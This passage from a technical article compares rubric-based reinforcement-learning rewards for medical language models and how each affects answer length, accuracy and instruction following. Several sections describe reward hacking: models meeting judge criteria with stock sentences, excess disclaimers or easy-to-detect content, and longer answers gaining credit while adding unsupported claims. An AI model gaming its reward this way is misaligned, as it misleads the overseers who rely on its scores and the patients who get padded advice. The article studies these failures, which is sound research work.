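| Physicians' criteria | 425 | −38% | 447 | −17% |
| Health-SCORE | 364 | −47% | 422 | −21% |

Answers became shorter under all three rewards, although each adds up or averages verdicts on separate criteria. An additive reward therefore doesn't always produce longer answers.

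### Why these answers became shorter

The starting model's answers were long for the task but not unusually long for a medical model. At four characters per token, 683 tokens is about 2,700 characters, close to the 3,000 that Qwen3-4B wrote before training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Qwen3-4B's answers then grew to almost four times that length, so a fairly long starting answer can't by itself explain why the two runs differed.

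The task probably matters more. In one example, a user describes a child's ear infection and treatment in a few phrases and asks for a SOAP note, the standard clinical record with sections for symptoms, findings, assessment and plan. The original 32B model added possible eardrum findings that the user never mentioned, along with advice on fever medicine and when to seek care. The trained model put the supplied facts under the four headings and added nothing else. The original model's note scored −0.25 and the trained model's scored 0.82. When the user has already supplied the facts, a good answer mostly rearranges them, and extra text is often made up. There is much more to add when the user writes only something like "My baby has a fever".

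The criteria also discourage additions. Under one, the response shouldn't be long, redundant or excessively detailed, and under another, it shouldn't invent or assume clinical information. A typical rubric has 11.5 criteria, so each carries about 9% of the reward, and a model that pads its answer can lose a noticeable amount. The researchers derived the general criteria from the physicians' own, so the physicians' rubrics must contain similar requirements. That would help explain why answers shrank considerably in both of those runs but only slightly with the five fixed qualities.

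The prompts may also have shortened the answers. During training, the researchers put the selected criteria in the system message, the instructions a model receives before the user's request, so the model could read that its answer should be short before writing it. The paper's length comparison doesn't include the untrained model with the same criteria in its prompt, which would show how much of the reduction came from the instructions rather than training.

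The KL penalty is a poor explanation. It pulls a model towards its starting behavior, so it should limit shortening as well as lengthening. Its coefficient was also only 0.0001, and additive training in the ProRubric study still produced very long answers with much larger coefficients.

### What Health-SCORE gained and lost

The 8B model trained with Health-SCORE scored 0.345 out of 1 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 0.278 for a model rewarded only for following instructions and 0.321 for one trained on criteria that a language model wrote for each prompt. Yang and colleagues describe Health-SCORE as competitive with training on the physicians' criteria. The 32B model improved in accuracy, instruction following and completeness, so its shorter answers don't seem to have omitted much that the physicians wanted. Communication quality was similar across methods, which is a little surprising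 if the removed text had made answers hard to read.

General criteria need careful selection. When the researchers applied all 29 criteria to every conversation, the 8B model scored 0.051 and the 32B model 0.279. With selection, they scored 0.345 and 0.416. One of the 29 requires the answer to provide a combination therapy, which makes no sense for most requests.

The researchers warn that a model could still take shortcuts in short answers, such as using stock phrases, adding too many disclaimers or concentrating on criteria that are easy for the judge to detect. For example, one criterion gives credit for suggesting a healthcare provider, and a single stock sentence can meet it in an answer of any length. The researchers recommend checking answers against independent criteria written by people and looking for repetitive wording.

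### Paying for brevity only when answers are good

The developers of *Baichuan-M2* designed their brevity reward, mentioned earlier, to shorten answers without encouraging the model to leave out necessary detail. Their training program first scores a group of answers to the same question on the rubric. It then adds a length reward to an answer's rubric score only if two conditions hold:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{4}{\sqrt{|o|}} & \text{if } P > \tau \text{ and } R_{\text{rubric}} \geq P \\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

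Here $|o|$ is the length of the output, $P$ is a percentile of the group's rubric scores, and $\tau$ is a quality threshold the developers set in advance. The first condition checks whether the group as a whole is good enough, and the second checks the individual answer. If the group fails the first condition, no answer in it gets a reward for being short.

The report defines $P$ inconsistently. In the text, $P$ is the 80th percentile, which about a fifth of the answers reach, but in the formula it is the 0.2 quantile, which about four fifths reach. In the following invented group, the threshold is 0.6.

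| Answer | Rubric score | Tokens | Total, following the formula | Total, following the text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.90 | 2,500 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.80 | 1,600 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.75 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.70 | 1,600 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.50 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Answer E is short but poor, and it gets no bonus under either the formula or the text's version. Under the formula, C overtakes B because it is much shorter, although B meets more of the rubric. Under the text's version, only A gets a bonus and B stays ahead of C. The formula therefore favors short answers more strongly and sacrifices more rubric coverage. The report doesn't give the threshold's value, which also affects how soon in training the bonus begins.

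Because of the square root, the bonus discourages added length less as answers get longer. Growing from 400 to 800 tokens lowers an answer's bonus by about 0.059, but growing from 4,000 to 4,400 lowers it by only about 0.003. If meeting one more criterion adds 0.03 to the reward, using 400 more tokens to meet it lowers the total reward in the first case but raises it in the second. The bonus would therefore do little to shorten the answers of a model that already writes very long ones.

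*Baichuan-M2* plots length and score on a random subset of HealthBench. Length fell while the score continued to rise, though the description gives no figures for either. The finished model scored 67.2 for completeness and 68.6 for communication on HealthBench, higher than the other models in the report's comparison. It had gone through several stages of training, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the length reward. The model also reasons before it answers, and its developers wanted to cut reasoning time as well as reading time, so some of the text removed may be reasoning that patients would never have read.

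### Taking points off for wrong content

A binary reward gives zero both to an answer that omits a fact and to one that gets it wrong, so a model that is unsure can only gain by guessing. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). The reward is the average of these scores, minus a penalty for very long answers.

In the paper's example, one answer gets two criteria right and a third wrong, while another gets one right and says nothing about the other two. Binary scoring gives them 2/3 and 1/3. Three-state scoring gives both 1/3, because it subtracts a point for the error.

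If the model attempts one more criterion and gets it right with probability $p$ and wrong otherwise, its expected gain on that criterion is $p$ under binary scoring. Under three-state scoring it is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

This is positive only if the model is right more than half the time. However, an extra false claim about something outside the rubric lowers the reward only slightly. Zhu and colleagues add two general criteria to every rubric, for factual correctness and appropriateness, but these are only two of an average of about 11.5 criteria.

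The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on 5,166 prompts, 90% of them medical, with reasoning switched off. The full method, also called ConRub-Med, adds a step for groups in which all eight answers earn the same reward. Plain GRPO learns nothing from such a group because no answer scores above the group's average. ConRub-Med divides the answers into four pairs and asks a judge to compare each pair in both orders. If the judge chooses the same answer both times, training favors that answer.

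The table compares runs with the same criteria. Length is the average length of training answers near the end of each run. The medical average covers six benchmarks, including HealthBench-Hard and PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts.

| Reward | Length (tokens) | HealthBench-Hard | PubMedQA | Medical average | IFEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | – | 6.30 | 76.40 | 45.98 | 87.25 |
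| Binary | 5,223 | 32.71 | 64.80 | 49.26 | 45.29 |
| Three-state | 4,738 | 36.40 | 71.60 | 51.51 | 44.36 |
| Full method | 4,481 | 38.98 | 71.80 | 51.76 | 74.68 |

Compared with binary scoring, three-state scoring shortened answers by 9%, and the full method, ConRub-Med, shortened them by 14%, to an average of 4,481 tokens. That is the shortest average among the runs that Zhu and colleagues compare, but it is still about 18,000 characters, over 50% longer than the average HealthBench answer from the additive model in the ProRubric study. All of Zhu and colleagues' runs had the same length penalty, which starts at 6,144 tokens and reaches a full point at 8,192, so it did not apply to answers of average length.

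### A higher reward with lower scores

The binary runs reached higher rewards during training (0.780 to 0.802) than the two three-state runs (0.751 and 0.753), but had lower medical averages. Zhu and colleagues consider this consistent with reward hacking, in which longer answers get credit for more criteria but also add unsupported claims.

The two rewards use different scales, though. For the same answer, the three-state reward is lower by the share of criteria that the judge marks as wrong. If the judge marked 3% to 5% of the criteria as wrong, that alone would account for the gap. The three-state models may therefore have met just as many criteria as the binary ones. The medical scores are better evidence, because every model was scored on the same tests. Auditing the claims in the answers would show more directly whether binary scoring produced more false statements.

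### The cost in following instructions

With both binary and three-state scoring, the model's accuracy on IFEval fell by more than 40 points, and length doesn't seem to be the reason. Three other binary runs used criteria from a single language model instead of those on which three models agreed. Over the first 340 or so updates, their answers were at least as long as those from the binary run in the table, but the models finished with IFEval scores of 80.6 to 82.8. They scored only 24 to 26 on HealthBench-Hard. Something about the agreed criteria helped with HealthBench-Hard and hurt instruction following, but the study doesn't establish what.

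The full method recovered about 30 of the lost IFEval points, although the judge's preferences affected only 240 of about 124,000 training answers. The judge chose the longer answer in 60 of 120 comparisons, so it didn't directly reward brevity. The full method scored higher at all four checkpoints that the researchers tested, but they trained only one model with each reward, and a second run could have ended with quite different IFEval scores.

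The researchers also trained a 32B model with the full method, and its IFEval score barely changed (87.25 before and 87.99 after). Its HealthBench-Hard score rose from 9.5 to 33.2, but its scores on three of the other medical tests fell. The largest drop was on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, from 22.4 to 17.6. A model can therefore give fuller medical answers without getting better at choosing correct ones.

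### One added criterion about directness

Adding a criterion against long-winded answers is much simpler than changing the scoring. The ProRubric study did this by adding the criterion on directness, scope and fit described earlier to every medical rubric, with the same wording each time.

With additive training, the criterion recovered 29% of the lost appropriateness but removed only 13% of the added text, and coverage rose slightly. Appropriateness also improved with ProRubric, while answers became only slightly shorter.

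The small effect on length is unsurprising for one criterion among about 30. The gain in appropriateness is harder to interpret. The model may have learned to put the main decision first or to adapt its advice to the user. But the consensus criteria used to measure success also require a clear and suitable decision, as the new criterion does, so some of the gain could come from training the model on something close to the test.

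A criterion like this also depends heavily on how much the judge treats as too much for a particular user. If the judge wrongly fails direct answers, training discourages good answers along with bloated ones.

### A price on every token of reasoning

Text that users don't normally read can also get longer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a short answer. A judge that can hear the recording checks the reasoning against a rubric. During training, the rubric loses criteria that all eight responses meet or all eight fail, and gains new ones based on where the responses differ.

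The researchers expected this reward to produce ever longer reasoning, because longer reasoning can meet more criteria. They therefore included a penalty on length:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \gamma R_{\text{rubric}} + \delta\left(1 - \frac{|o|}{L}\right)$$

The first term rewards a correct answer in the required format. The coefficients $\gamma$ and $\delta$ weight the rubric and brevity, $|o|$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $L$ is a reference length. Meeting another criterion of weight $w$ raises the total reward only if it adds fewer than $\gamma w L/\delta$ tokens. With invented values of $\gamma = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $w = 0.2$, the limit is 400 tokens. Unlike Baichuan-M2's bonus, this penalty subtracts the same amount for each token however long the reasoning already is, and it applies to poor responses as well as good ones.

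A length penalty can also cut too much reasoning. When the reward depends only on the final answer, reasoning earns no credit of its own, so a model may learn to guess with hardly any. Yu and colleagues report that length stabilized with their combination, without growing indefinitely or collapsing.

Accuracy also improved. On MMSU, a test with 5,000 questions about spoken language, the trained model scored 65.9%, compared with 60.6% for the starting model. Nearly all of the gain was on perception questions, which rose from 42.5% to 52.8%, while reasoning questions rose only from 79.8% to 80.5%. These figures compare the full method with the starting model, so they don't show how the length penalty alone affected accuracy. They also provide little evidence about buried advice, since the final answers are choices from a list.

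### Comparing the costs

The next table compares the methods with the most relevant available baseline. The last row comes from the KL experiments described earlier.

| Method | Effect on length | Gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Health-SCORE | 47% shorter than the starting model | Higher HealthBench scores, no clear gain in communication |
| Baichuan-M2 | Shorter, amount not stated | Scores kept rising |
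| ConRub-Med, full method | 14% shorter than binary scoring | Higher medical average, but IFEval 12.6 points below the starting model |
| Added directness criterion | 9% shorter than additive training | Coverage up 1.6 points, appropriateness up 8.2 |
| Audio length penalty | Stable reasoning length | Higher accuracy, separate cost of the penalty unclear |
| Strong KL penalty | 65% shorter than additive training | About two thirds of the coverage gain lost |

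Only the strong KL penalty clearly reduced coverage. It limits every change, while the other methods target length or particular kinds of content.

The methods also affect learning speed differently. Yang and colleagues found that putting their criteria in the prompt raised scores earlier in training. Baichuan-M2's bonus applies only once answers are good enough, so it shouldn't slow early learning, but the model may have learned to write long answers by then.

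In the ConRub-Med run, the share of groups whose answers all earned the same reward rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. In 85% of those later ties, all eight answers had earned the maximum reward. A small bonus for brevity would be useful in such groups, because it would favor the shortest of eight answers that all meet the rubric. Zhu and colleagues instead used their pairwise judge on tied groups, and it returned a usable preference in only about one in ten.
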